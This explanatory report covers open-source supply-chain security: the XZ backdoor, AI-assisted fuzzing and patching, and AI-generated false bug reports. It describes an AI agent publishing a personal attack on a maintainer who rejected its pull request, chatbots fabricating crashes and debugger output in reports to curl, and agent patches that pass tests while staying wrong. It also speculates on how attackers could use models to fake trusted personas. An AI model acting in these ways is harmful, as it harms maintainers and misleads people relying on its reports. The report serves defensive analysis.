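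Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan, and Mastronardi (2026) argues in *Half a Second*, a book about the attack, that nobody may ever do so. In 2024, a system administrator at the Electronic Frontier Foundation told The Intercept that nothing yet indicated whether a state, a hacking group or a rogue developer was responsible. A discussion published by the security company Duo pointed out that a team may have shared the name. It is also unclear whether Hans Jansen, who in 2023 contributed a feature that the backdoor later relied on, was part of the operation from the start.

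Time zones have not established who was behind Jia Tan. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, counted 676 of Jia Tan's changes with timestamps eight hours ahead of Universal Time, as in China, and 14 with timestamps two or three hours ahead, as in eastern Europe. But anyone can set a computer to a different time zone. Within two days, Colomar also found a mistake in his timestamp analysis with the help of a script by Bachmeyer (2024).

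The attacker's purpose is just as uncertain, because the backdoor could have run any command and there is no record of it running one. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) attributes more than 500 patches to the Jia Tan account, across several projects and not just XZ. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) mentions one of them, a suspicious 2021 change to libarchive, another compression library.

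### What a takeover by trust costs

The two attackers gained access mainly by putting in time and work. The last column of the table is inference, since there is no evidence that either attacker used a language model.

| Cost to the attacker | event-stream | XZ Utils | Could a language model lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | About a month from the first harmless changes to the malicious code | More than two years | Not for one project, but it could wait in many at once |
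| Useful work | A few updates and examples | Patches, reviews, translations, releases and user support | Yes, by a lot |
| Personas | Two account names | Jia Tan and probably several supporting accounts | The writing, but not an account's age or people who have met its owner |
| A target under strain | A maintainer who had lost interest | A lone maintainer in poor health | The search for one |
| Working planted code | Theft from one company's customers | A hidden way into servers | Probably in part |

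AI would save an attacker the most effort on the useful work that earns trust. Przymus and Durieux found that most of the lines Jia Tan changed were in documentation and translations, not program code. They suspect the translations were made with automatic tools or copied from other projects, because they covered so many languages. A language model can do such work in minutes, and coding agents can now write and test ordinary patches as well. Przymus and Durieux expect this to make false credibility easier to build. Honest contributors would also be harder to recognize. In 2021 a year of decent patches was evidence that somebody cared about a project, because few people would do so much dull work for any other reason. By 2026 it is weaker evidence. Przymus and Durieux propose crediting automated changes to the tool instead of the person, but that depends on contributors admitting what they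 used, and an attacker would not.

A model could keep several fake personas consistent for years, each with its own style and opinions, whereas the accounts that pressed Collin wrote a few emails and disappeared. But it cannot give a new account a ten-year history, or colleagues who remember its owner from a conference. Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam suggest asking whether anyone has met a project's committers at events or in working groups. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a government meeting on software supply chains also thought it important to know who develops the software they use. Such checks would make attackers do more work of a kind that models do little to reduce, but would also shut out honest contributors who prefer to stay anonymous or can't afford to travel.

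Attackers can't easily shorten the wait, because maintainers extend trust over months and Linux distributions release on their own schedules. Przymus and Durieux say the XZ campaign lasted 2.6 years, though their start and end dates are two years and five months apart. A person can keep up that effort in only a few projects, but an attacker with agents might try fifty. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, a figure chosen only for illustration, at least one of fifty independent attempts would succeed 64% of the time. Real attempts would not be independent. Shared habits would make the campaigns easier to connect to one another, and the exposure of one would prompt other maintainers to re-examine unfamiliar contributors who had offered them help.

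Models could also make strained maintainers easier to find, since much of the evidence is public. Collin, for example, discussed his health on an open mailing list. But agents could also relieve some of that strain by reviewing patches and answering routine questions. Collin might then have had less need for a second maintainer. Such help would have done little for Tarr, who no longer wanted to be responsible for event-stream.

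Today's models have many of the skills needed to plant the code, which differ from those needed to win trust. It is less clear that they would prevent the kind of mistake that exposed both attacks, since each was discovered through a side effect on someone else's machine. Many attackers may not try to win trust, because stealing a maintainer's account avoids most of this work. Account theft became the more common method in 2025 and 2026. Even with a model, an attacker who seeks trust still needs the maintainer to agree to share control. If releases had required two people's approval, Jia Tan would have needed Collin to approve each one, though Collin might have done so, since he had missed harmful changes before.

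### Rare cases found by luck

Both successful takeovers in these six years were found by accident, so the low count is weak evidence that the danger is small, and others may have gone unnoticed. According to *Beneath the Mask* (2025), nobody had yet tried to search other projects automatically for behaviour like Jia Tan's. Few cases are known partly because this search has not been done.

Searching for impostors would not give a clear answer either. Przymus and Durieux note that Jia Tan behaved much like a keen and skilled volunteer. If one new maintainer in 10,000 were an impostor, a detector might catch 90% of impostors and wrongly flag only 1% of honest people. Checking 10,000 new maintainers would then most likely flag the one impostor, along with about 100 honest people, and somebody would have to investigate them all.

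Nobody can therefore say with confidence whether such takeovers are rare or common. There may be no other Jia Tan, or there may be several who have not yet published anything harmful. Undetected large-scale theft is less likely than undetected spying, because victims notice missing money, while a spy may use a backdoor on only a handful of servers. Such takeovers are worth guarding against even if they are rare, since the XZ backdoor might have reached a stable Linux release had it gone unnoticed for another month. If AI models make trust easier to fake, attempts should become more frequent, but nobody can measure the increase without knowing how many there were before 2024.

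## 2016 to 2025: automated fuzzing and the first AI-written patches

Planted code is hard to search for, and people found it by chance in both event-stream and XZ Utils. Accidental flaws are easier to look for because fuzzing finds many of them automatically. Large open-source projects were already fuzzing their code routinely by 2023, when engineers began adding language models to the process. At first, the models prepared libraries for fuzzing. By 2025, they were also finding flaws that fuzzing had missed and writing the patches.

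### How a fuzzer finds a flaw

Most modern fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they measure which parts of a program each input reaches and use the result to choose what to try next. To fuzz the hypothetical subtitle library, a developer first compiles it with extra instructions that record which code runs, then gives the fuzzer a few valid subtitle files, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, mutates it, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a line or splicing in part of another file, and runs the library on the mutated file. If the file reaches code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps it as a new starting point. Otherwise, it discards the file. It can repeat this process thousands of times a second for months.

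Keeping the promising files greatly reduces the number of attempts a fuzzer needs. Suppose the library reads a rare subtitle format only when the file begins with a particular four-byte marker. There are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible markers, so blind guessing would take billions of attempts. But if the library compares the marker one byte at a time, a file with the right first byte runs slightly more code, so the fuzzer keeps it and goes on to the second byte. Each byte takes about 256 attempts on average, so roughly 1,000 changes to the right bytes are enough. This advantage disappears if the program checks everything at once. When a file has to contain a correct checksum, a number computed from the rest of its contents, nearly every mutation makes the checksum wrong, and a file with a nearly correct checksum runs the same code as one with a random checksum.

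The fuzzer also has to detect failures. Reading past the end of a subtitle may not crash the program, since the neighbouring memory might also be readable. Developers therefore fuzz with a sanitizer, a tool that checks memory accesses while the program runs and stops it at the first invalid one. The fuzzer saves the file that caused the failure and a list of the functions that were running. A maintainer can use the file to reproduce the failure immediately, which removes much of the work of triage. However, a fuzzer that detects only crashes will not find a missing permission check, because the program keeps running normally.

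### The harness

A library does nothing until a program calls it, so a fuzzer needs a harness, also called a fuzz target. This is a small program that passes the fuzzer's bytes to the library. A harness for the subtitle library might be ten lines long, but it is hard to choose which functions to call, in what order and with which settings. If the harness calls only the function for single-line entries, the fuzzer can run for years without testing the function for entries that span several lines.

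Writing a good harness therefore takes the same knowledge of the code as writing a good patch, and in a thinly maintained library one or two people have it. They also have to get the library to build in the fuzzing environment. *Raise or Check?* (2026), a study of when to continue fuzzing, mentions that such an environment is difficult to set up. Later changes to the library can also break its harness. Kilian and Ingram acknowledge in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that fuzzing adds to maintainers' security work, since they must maintain their harnesses and fix what the fuzzer finds. A maintainer with five hours a week may reasonably decide not to do either.

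### OSS-Fuzz and AI-written harnesses

Google started OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz important open-source projects for free. A project supplies its harnesses and build instructions, and Google supplies the computers. By default OSS-Fuzz rebuilds each project once a day, fuzzes it, checks that old bugs have not returned and publishes a report of which code the fuzzer reached. According to *Does Programming Language Matter?* (2026), the service has helped projects find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs.

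In August 2025, OSS-Fuzz covered 1,320 projects, about one for every 9,000 packages on ecosyste.ms. Most of the other packages are small, and many are in languages that prevent the memory errors that fuzzing finds best. But a small C library with one maintainer gets no benefit until somebody enrols it. The first weeks after enrolment may be the hardest. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), which covers 1.12 million fuzzing sessions in 878 projects, found a high detection rate early on because many bugs were already there when a project joined. People usually have to fix these bugs by hand, and *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with Agentic AI in OSS-Fuzz* warns that some vulnerabilities may stay unpatched as a result.

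In August 2023 Google's engineers announced that they were using language models to write harnesses. Google (2024) divides a developer's work into five steps:

1. Draft a harness.
2. Fix the errors that stop it compiling.
3. Run it briefly and correct obvious mistakes.
4. Run it for longer and work out what caused each crash.
5. Fix the vulnerabilities.

The early version did the first two steps, and by November 2024 the model could do the first four. The engineers had also begun giving it each project's function definitions, data types and existing tests, so that it had fewer details to invent.

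The new harnesses covered more than 370,000 additional lines of code across 272 C and C++ projects, or about 1,400 per project. In one project, the covered code grew from 77 lines to 5,434. Fuzzing with AI-written or AI-improved harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in projects that OSS-Fuzz had already fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours.

One of the 26 flaws was in OpenSSL and could make the library write outside the memory meant for the data. Google thinks it had probably been there for two decades and that none of the harnesses people had written could reach it. Google reported it on 16 September 2024, and OpenSSL published a fix a month later. The flaw was much less serious than Heartbleed, with a severity score of 4.3 out of 10 (The Hacker News, 2024). But it went unnoticed through ten years of extra attention to OpenSSL after 2014, which suggests that less famous libraries contain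 similar flaws.

An AI-written harness also found a new vulnerability in cJSON, a library that reads JSON, a common data format. The vulnerability was in a function for which people had already written a harness. Running a line of code once does not test it under every condition. For instance, the line that copies a subtitle is harmless as long as the stated length is right.

### Big Sleep

A language model can also look for mistakes by reading the code. Big Sleep, an agent built by Google's security research team Project Zero and Google DeepMind, searches for vulnerabilities this way. Google Project Zero (2024) describes Big Sleep's first real find, a memory flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite. The developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before it reached a released version. SecurityWeek reports that Google's researchers had tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing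 and failed.

In 2025 Big Sleep found a second SQLite flaw with help from Google's intelligence on attackers. Google's *A summer of security* states that only attackers had known about the flaw and that they were likely to use it soon. If so, finding it was more useful than finding a flaw that nobody might ever have noticed. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports that Big Sleep also found flaws in projects such as FFmpeg and ImageMagick, which process video and images.

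The best comparison of the two methods comes from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, counted 45 vulnerabilities that Big Sleep found in six months and 37 that a specialised fuzzer found, with an overlap of 25%. This way of counting tends to understate the overlap, and separate experiments on flaws reported since 2023 put it at about 60%. By either figure, many flaws were within reach of only one method, and Groß recommends using both. V8 has its own fuzzer and a company's security staff. In a small library with poor harnesses, a model that reads code might have a larger advantage over fuzzing, but attackers could also use such a model without writing a harness.

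### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether machines could find and patch flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 entrants reached the final in August 2025. Their systems ran for about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language-model use.

The organisers copied real open-source projects and planted flaws in them, most modelled on past vulnerabilities. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes 48 scored challenges, drawn from 24 C and Java projects, with 63 planted flaws in all. In 16 challenges, a system had to search the whole project. In the other 32, it examined a recent change, as a reviewer of a pull request would. The systems also judged 13 alerts from code-scanning tools, five of which were false.

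Scoring reflected how much developer time each result would save. A working patch earned three to six points, an input that triggered a flaw earned one or two, and a correct verdict on an alert earned at most one. Teams could gain up to seven points by correctly linking findings about the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. Systems earned less for slow answers and for submitting many wrong ones, but the accuracy penalty was mild. A system with 40% accuracy on a challenge lost 13% of its points for that challenge.

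DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. Team Atlanta, led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, won the $4 million first prize.

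Zhang and colleagues later tested how many of the competition's flaws ordinary fuzzing could find. With up to six hours for each harness, it found 34 of the 63 (30 of the 40 in C, but only 4 of the 23 in Java). Six of the seven finalists each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed. Many of these were in recently changed code, which a model could read to work out an input that would break it. Others required an input in a strict format, such as a spreadsheet or an encoded web address, which random mutation almost never produces. Much of the difference in the teams' scores, however, came from reliability. Team Atlanta's system kept working throughout, while three others broke down. Two of these probably failed because the compiled files for Wireshark, a network analyser, took up about a terabyte of disk space.

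The organisers left five further challenges unscored because they lacked harnesses. The other projects had between one and 55 harnesses each. The contest therefore measured what AI can do once somebody has prepared a project for fuzzing, which may not have happened in a thinly maintained library.

DARPA's best-known figure is an average cost of about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines this as the cost of one successful submission of any kind, which could be just a correct verdict on an alert, so it is not the price of a fix. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. This overstates the price of one fix because it includes seven teams doing the same work. Neither figure includes the two years spent building the systems or the time of the people who checked the patches.

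### The contest's real flaws and its tools

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 in August 2025, with 11 patches. Zhang and colleagues count 25, of which the teams patched 12. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* gives 27. Engineers reproduced all 27 before anyone reported them to maintainers, but some still turned out not to be security problems. Apache POI, which reads Microsoft Office files, warns developers to expect any kind of error when it processes a document, so it does not treat a file that merely causes an error as a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the flaws, but the affected project had not fixed it.

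All seven teams published their systems as open source, but *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year later. They depended on the contest's cloud service, which the organisers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines, and no team had designed its components for others to reuse. Chin and colleagues built a common framework, also called OSS-CRS, that lets such systems run on one computer and caps their spending on models. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects using this framework.

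OSS-CRS joined OpenSSF in April 2026, as Diecks (2026) describes in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*. Georgia Tech (2026) said that Atlantis could now run on a laptop, so a small project can afford to try it. But OSS-CRS requires projects to be in the OSS-Fuzz format, so the owner of the subtitle library would first have to set up the build and the harnesses.

Open-source projects have benefited from the tools mainly because the teams run them and send in the results. DARPA set aside $1.4 million for this work, and by March 2026 the teams had earned $830,000 of it by finding 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Woeste gives separate totals, which may overlap with these. One finalist, FuzzingBrain, found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and the maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects; nine were fixed, and fixes for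 eight more were in progress. These figures don't measure how many maintainers run the tools themselves. A maintainer with little time probably gets more from a checked report with a patch than from a tool they have to run, but the supply of such reports depends on the teams' continued interest and funding.

### CodeMender

Google DeepMind built CodeMender, an agent that finds the causes of flaws and repairs them. Popa and Flynn (2025), in *Introducing CodeMender*, reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its security fixes in six months. The agent uses a debugger, searches the code, and tests its own changes. A separate model compares the old and new code and flags changes that might break something. In one example, the crash report showed data overflowing a block of memory, but CodeMender traced the cause to a different part of the program, which incorrectly tracked nested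 elements in an XML file.

CodeMender can also rewrite code that has no known flaw. Its developers used it on parts of libwebp, an image library with a memory flaw that attackers had exploited to break into iPhones. The agent added annotations that make the compiler insert length checks, so that a similar mistake in those parts would no longer let an attacker run code. For a thinly maintained library, such a rewrite could be more valuable than a single patch because it deals with flaws before anyone has to triage a report. But a maintainer has to review many more changed lines at once.

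Human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. Popa and Flynn do not say how many patches those reviewers rejected, so readers cannot tell from the 72 accepted fixes how often the agent was right.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz. C and C++ projects now receive a proposed patch with some reports of memory flaws, without having to change their settings. Kilian and Ingram say that Google sends no patches to projects that restrict AI-written code, and that any project can opt out. Google's engineers review the patches as a temporary measure during the trial phase. If they stop, the maintainer will be the first person to read each patch. Poireault (2026) reports in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* that Google also offers the agent to customers, who can have it attack their own code in an isolated environment to confirm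 that a flaw is exploitable.

### How a patch can pass and still be wrong

According to *SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Li, Shezan and colleagues, 2025), a good security patch must fix the flaw, add no new ones and preserve the program's intended behaviour. Automated systems test these conditions indirectly by applying the patch, rebuilding the program, rerunning it on the input that made it crash and then running the project's own tests. Some also fuzz the patched program for a few minutes to look for other ways of reaching the flaw.

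A patch that passes all these checks may still be incorrect. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) points out that the flaw may remain reachable by a path that no check tried. Either possible mistake in the subtitle fix could go undetected. If an agent protected only the function for single-line entries, the reported file would no longer cause a crash and the tests would pass. If it rejected harmless files from the old subtitle editor, the tests would catch this only if they included such a file. A small library is likely to have few tests, so automatic checks may be weakest for the projects with the least time for human review.

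*PatchBench* (Shen, Li et al., 2026) describes a real bug in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. The mruby compiler translates a program into simple instructions, which another part of mruby runs. When a function call has 15 or more arguments, the compiler should pack them into a list, but a wrong number in its code sometimes caused it to leave them unpacked. The part that ran the instructions then read invalid memory while looking for the list. The developers corrected the number. An AI agent instead added a check, at the place where the program had crashed, that the value there was a list.

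The agent's patch stopped the reported crash, but other functions could still crash in the same way. Also, if the first argument was itself a list, it passed the new check, and mruby treated it as the complete set of arguments. The program then kept running and produced a wrong answer, which is harder to notice than a crash.

### Measured error rates

Researchers have measured how often patches that pass automatic checks are wrong by reading them one at a time. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 planted flaws from the DARPA final to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running a model from early 2025. It produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but 20 of them (38%) were wrong. Among the more accurate finalists in the contest, 16% to 21% of patches were wrong. These finalists tended to test each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzz it afterwards or have a model criticise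 it. One finalist, Shellphish, submitted no wrong patches, probably because it filtered them strictly.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the test with ten combinations of agents and newer models, and its researchers reviewed all 630 results by hand. The best combination fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for the 2025 model. But about a fifth of its passing patches were still wrong, as were about 40% of the weakest combination's. The most common fault among the 145 wrong patches was a change to the program's normal behaviour, such as an added check that made a function return before finishing its work. Many others stopped the crash without removing its cause.

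PatchBench is a harder test. Shen and colleagues chose 213 tasks in which the proper fix lies outside the functions listed in the crash report, so an agent cannot simply patch the place where the program failed. They also altered the code around each flaw, because about a quarter of the agents' patches on an older set of public vulnerabilities closely resembled the developers' own and may have come from memory. They checked each patch against many variants of the crashing input and compared the patched program's output on harmless inputs with that of a correctly patched version.

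Across 11 agents, 83% of patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved only 45% of the tasks. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex, stopped the crash in 97% of tasks and solved 59%. With a budget of $25 per task instead of $5, it solved just under 62%. About 7% of the Codex patches that passed the stricter checks still left part of the cause in place.

| Study | Agent | Flaws correctly patched | Passing patches that were wrong |
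|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Code with an early 2025 model | 52% | 38% |
| Team Atlanta | Ten combinations, February 2026 | 57% to 71% | About 20% to 40% |
| Shen and colleagues | Codex with a mid-2026 model | 59% | 39% |

The figures in the last column are not strictly comparable. Zhang and colleagues, like Team Atlanta, counted a patch as passing if it stopped the crash and passed the project's tests, whereas the PatchBench figure includes every patch that stopped the original crash. PatchBench also leaves out the easier flaws, so its results do not mean that agents stopped improving in 2026. The first two rows cover the same flaws and show clear progress within about a year.

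Li and colleagues cite a finding that about 12% of developers' own security patches are defective, with 7% not fully fixing the flaw and 5% introducing a new one. Nearly all the error rates for AI agents are higher, though the comparison is rough because the figures come from different flaws. Mierczuk and colleagues gave the most pessimistic assessment. After a test of six difficult vulnerabilities, they concluded that highly automated repair is currently more likely to change a program's behaviour, add flaws or hide them than to fix them. The DARPA flaws were more varied and generally easier, and the best agents fixed most of them.

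Choosing among several patches reduces errors. Team Atlanta had a model compare passing patches from different agents and select one, which usually worked better than relying on any single agent. Choosing from three candidates worked about as well as choosing from ten. Wrong patches often had redundant checks or changed unrelated code, which made them look clumsier beside correct ones. A maintainer could benefit from the same comparison, but would have to pay for three agents and trust the model's choice.

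A wrong patch that passes every automatic check is dangerous because the maintainer thinks the bug is fixed and closes the report, while the release shows attackers which part of the code to examine. With the best agents of early 2026, a maintainer who accepted ten patches that had passed these checks could expect about two to be wrong, and would have to review all ten to find them.

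## 2024 to early 2026: false AI-written reports and the end of curl's bug bounty

From late 2024, the maintainers of curl had to check a growing number of AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. Maintainers call unchecked, mostly worthless AI-generated reports or code "AI slop". Curl transfers data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, does this inside phones, cars, printers and games consoles. Daniel Stenberg, who started the project in 1996, estimates that up to 30 billion copies are in use. He is its only full-time developer, and the rest of the team are volunteers. The case is unusually well documented because Stenberg publishes the worst reports as well as his figures.

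### A report with nothing real in it

In May 2025 a stranger told the curl team about a "novel exploit" in its handling of HTTP/3, the newest version of the protocol for fetching web pages. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg recalled the report. It looked legitimate and included instructions for setting up a test, code to demonstrate the attack, and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program was doing when it crashed. Such output is usually good evidence because it suggests that the sender ran the program and saw it fail.

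In his slides for the talk *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, Stenberg (2026) listed what was made up in the report. The function said to contain the flaw did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session was fabricated, including the values in the processor's registers. Stenberg said he was still inexperienced with such reports and wasted far too much time on this one.

He has since learned to recognise the style. AI-written reports tend to be very polite and long, in perfect English, with headline-style capitals in the title and many bullet points. When he asks a question, the reply often starts with an apology and then goes off topic, because the sender is only copying messages to and from a chatbot. But style is a poor test of whether a flaw is real, because a careful researcher who writes in a second language might use a model to polish an accurate report, and people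 also send nonsense they wrote themselves.

### Cheap to write, slow to refute

In RedMonk's *How Daniel Stenberg, founder of cURL, is Navigating the AI Onslop*, Stenberg says that two years earlier, anyone who sent a security report of any substance had spent time thinking, testing and verifying. Now someone can ask a chatbot for a security problem in curl, tell it to make the problem sound horrible, and send the answer. This takes the sender almost no effort but gives the team a couple of hours of work.

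The team can't reply as quickly, because it has to establish that the reported vulnerability doesn't exist. A search takes seconds to show that a function named in the report isn't in curl's code, but the sender may have got the name wrong or meant a function in one of curl's dependencies. If the demonstration doesn't crash curl, the maintainer may have set up the test incorrectly. Each invented detail is one more thing to check. The team checks carefully because dismissing a real report leaves a vulnerability in billions of devices, which is far worse than losing an evening to a false one.

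Many senders mean well. Stenberg thinks they believe that a chatbot will find a vulnerability if asked, and that they should report it. Reports are much better when the sender checks the AI's findings first. In autumn 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers ran a specialised AI code analyser on curl, sorted through its findings himself and sent the team the most promising ones. By February 2026 curl had fixed more than 100 issues that AI tools had found.

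### What 181 reports cost

Curl received 181 reports in 2025, roughly as many as in the previous two years combined, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Is Finding More Bugs Than Open-Source Teams Can Fight Off* (2026). About two a week arrived until mid-July, so about five a week must have arrived after that. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports identified real vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), that share fell below 5% in 2025, which means at most nine reports.

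Only some of the other 172 or more reports were AI slop. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg classed about 20% of the year's submissions so far as AI slop and about 5% as genuine, which leaves about three-quarters that were wrong for other reasons. He suspected that AI had misled many of those senders too, but could not be sure. In his 2026 slides, he estimated that 30% to 70% of submissions were slop and said the exact rate was hard to assess. Some reports described ordinary bugs worth fixing. Seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026, and Stenberg (2026) wrote in a weekly newsletter that some of them described proper bugs but none described a vulnerability.

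The curl security team had seven members in 2025. Stenberg estimated that each report occupied three or four of them, for between half an hour and three hours each. That gives a wide range for the year:

- Low estimate: 181 reports × 3 people × 0.5 hours ≈ 270 person-hours
- High estimate: 181 reports × 4 people × 3 hours ≈ 2,170 person-hours

The true figure is probably well inside this range, because some reports must have taken longer to check than others. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF suggested two to eight hours per report, which would put the total at 360 to 1,450 hours.

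Stenberg says his fellow team members might have only three hours a week for curl, or 156 hours a year. If all seven had shared the reports equally, each would have spent between 39 and 310 hours on them. That is between a quarter and about twice the time such a volunteer has for curl in a year.

Each real flaw also took more triage time to find. When 15% of reports were real, the team spent 10 to 80 person-hours on triage per confirmed vulnerability. At 5%, the same effort per report comes to 30 to 240 person-hours.

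### Ending the bounty

Since April 2019 curl had run a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real vulnerabilities. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one, which Stenberg thinks is why every reporter claimed to have found a critical flaw. In total, the bounty paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each. A separate project, the Internet Bug Bounty, supplied the money, so the main burden on curl was the time its maintainers spent.

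Stenberg tried milder measures before ending the bounty on 31 January 2026. He required senders to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly ridiculing bad reports helped a little. He decided against charging a fee because international payments are a lot of work and a fee would deter some people who had found real flaws.

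It is hard to tell how much difference ending the bounty made. On 4 February Stenberg wrote that early data suggested it might not change much, but later that month reported that the flood had "dried out substantially". However, curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne, a bounty platform, to GitHub, and some senders may not yet have found the new address. Curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Reports then came back in large numbers but were of much higher quality, according to Stenberg's *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

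Money was probably only part of the attraction. HackerOne's figures for the year before the bounty ended showed no meaningful increase in reports to Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid rewards. An audience member at Stenberg's talk said that reports to their project had increased by 600%, although it had never offered a bounty. Curl is famous, and people want credit for finding a CVE in it. Reports to Node.js did increase later. OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up* counted more than 30 between 15 December and 15 January, compared with the usual six or seven a month. Node.js responded by requiring people who submit reports through HackerOne to have a minimum quality score.

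### Agents that submit on their own

Until early 2026, a person usually had to copy a chatbot's answer into a report form. OpenClaw, a free open-source agent, made that unnecessary. Axios reports that almost anyone can set it up to search projects for bugs and send the reports by itself. Robinson estimated that a popular project used to get two or three reports a week and a less popular one about one a month, while some projects now receive hundreds at once.

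Most AI slop still goes to popular projects, which have more people to deal with it. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports the same pattern from a Linux Foundation survey. Maintainers of smaller projects worry that they will start getting it too. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, told Axios that "we're all just praying" not to be the next target.

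In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved that task for human contributors, according to PC Gamer. The agent's account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked Shambaugh personally and attributed his decision to "ego and insecurity". An apology followed the next day.

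Nobody knows for certain how far the agent acted alone. Shambaugh (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours into that period. This suggests that a machine was at work, but doesn't show what its instructions were. The operator later came forward anonymously, called the agent a social experiment, and denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance. The agent's configuration file told it to have strong opinions and not to back down, but not to attack anyone.

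In a later post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprinted, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His estimates rely partly on the account of the operator, who has an interest in playing down their role.

Like the emails that pressed Lasse Collin to share control of XZ Utils, the post tried to make a volunteer feel guilty for saying no. There is no sign that the proposed code was malicious, and the attack did not get it accepted. But Shambaugh already knew about such agents, recognised this one immediately and had time to publish a reply the same day. He expects the next thousand targets won't be ready. Someone who did want to plant malicious code could use an agent to research a maintainer and write personal criticism with very little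 effort.

### Restrictions on outsiders

Many projects now limit outside contributions. GitHub lets maintainers accept pull requests only from collaborators they have already admitted (Chiang, 2026, *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects*). *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes projects that refuse all outside pull requests, including tldraw, a toolkit for drawing apps. Their maintainers prefer to have their own agents write the changes. ESLint, a tool that checks JavaScript code, has ended its paid contributor programme, according to *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration* (Gooding, 2026).

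As of January 2026, curl had no such trouble with pull requests. About 200 automated checks run on each one, and no human needs to look at it until it passes. Automated checks help less in a small library with few tests, and even curl can't screen security reports this way, because a human has to judge their claims.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as slop. Their number rose in mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Maintainers rarely accepted them and typically closed them within three days. Only 14% of senders disclosed using AI. These figures depend on what maintainers chose to label, so part of the rise may reflect greater suspicion, and some labels may be wrong. Most maintainers gave no reason. The reasons others gave ranged from build failures to the code looking like AI.

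An honest beginner who receives that label learns neither what was wrong with the code nor how to show that they wrote it. In *My plan for reviewing PRs in Open Source Projects*, Lamb (2026) explains why he now gives newcomers less attention. He helps maintain Apache DataFusion, a tool for querying data, and used to review newcomers' work first because the project needed programmers and he saw teaching them as an investment. Then some contributors began submitting ten or more pull requests in a day, and DataFusion limited how many each person could have open. Lamb's comments often drew what looked like unedited AI replies within minutes, and he learned little from them. He now plans to concentrate on people who use the software.

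Lamb thinks beginners lose less from this than they once would have, because they can now learn faster from AI tools than from an overworked maintainer. Libraries may lose more, because newcomers often revive abandoned projects, and a project that accepts changes only from existing members cannot easily find its next maintainer. Quality scores create a similar problem for people reporting a flaw for the first time, although Node.js also lets them ask for advice on Slack.

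### Does exhaustion lead to takeovers?

Slop could also make takeovers easier. A maintainer worn out by false reports may review changes less carefully, abandon the project, or accept help from someone they would otherwise have questioned, and an attacker could exploit any of these. The OpenJS Foundation calls burnout and the loss of maintainers "real security risks". Stenberg warns in his slides that exhaustion may affect a project's quality, which could become a problem for everyone who depends on the project.

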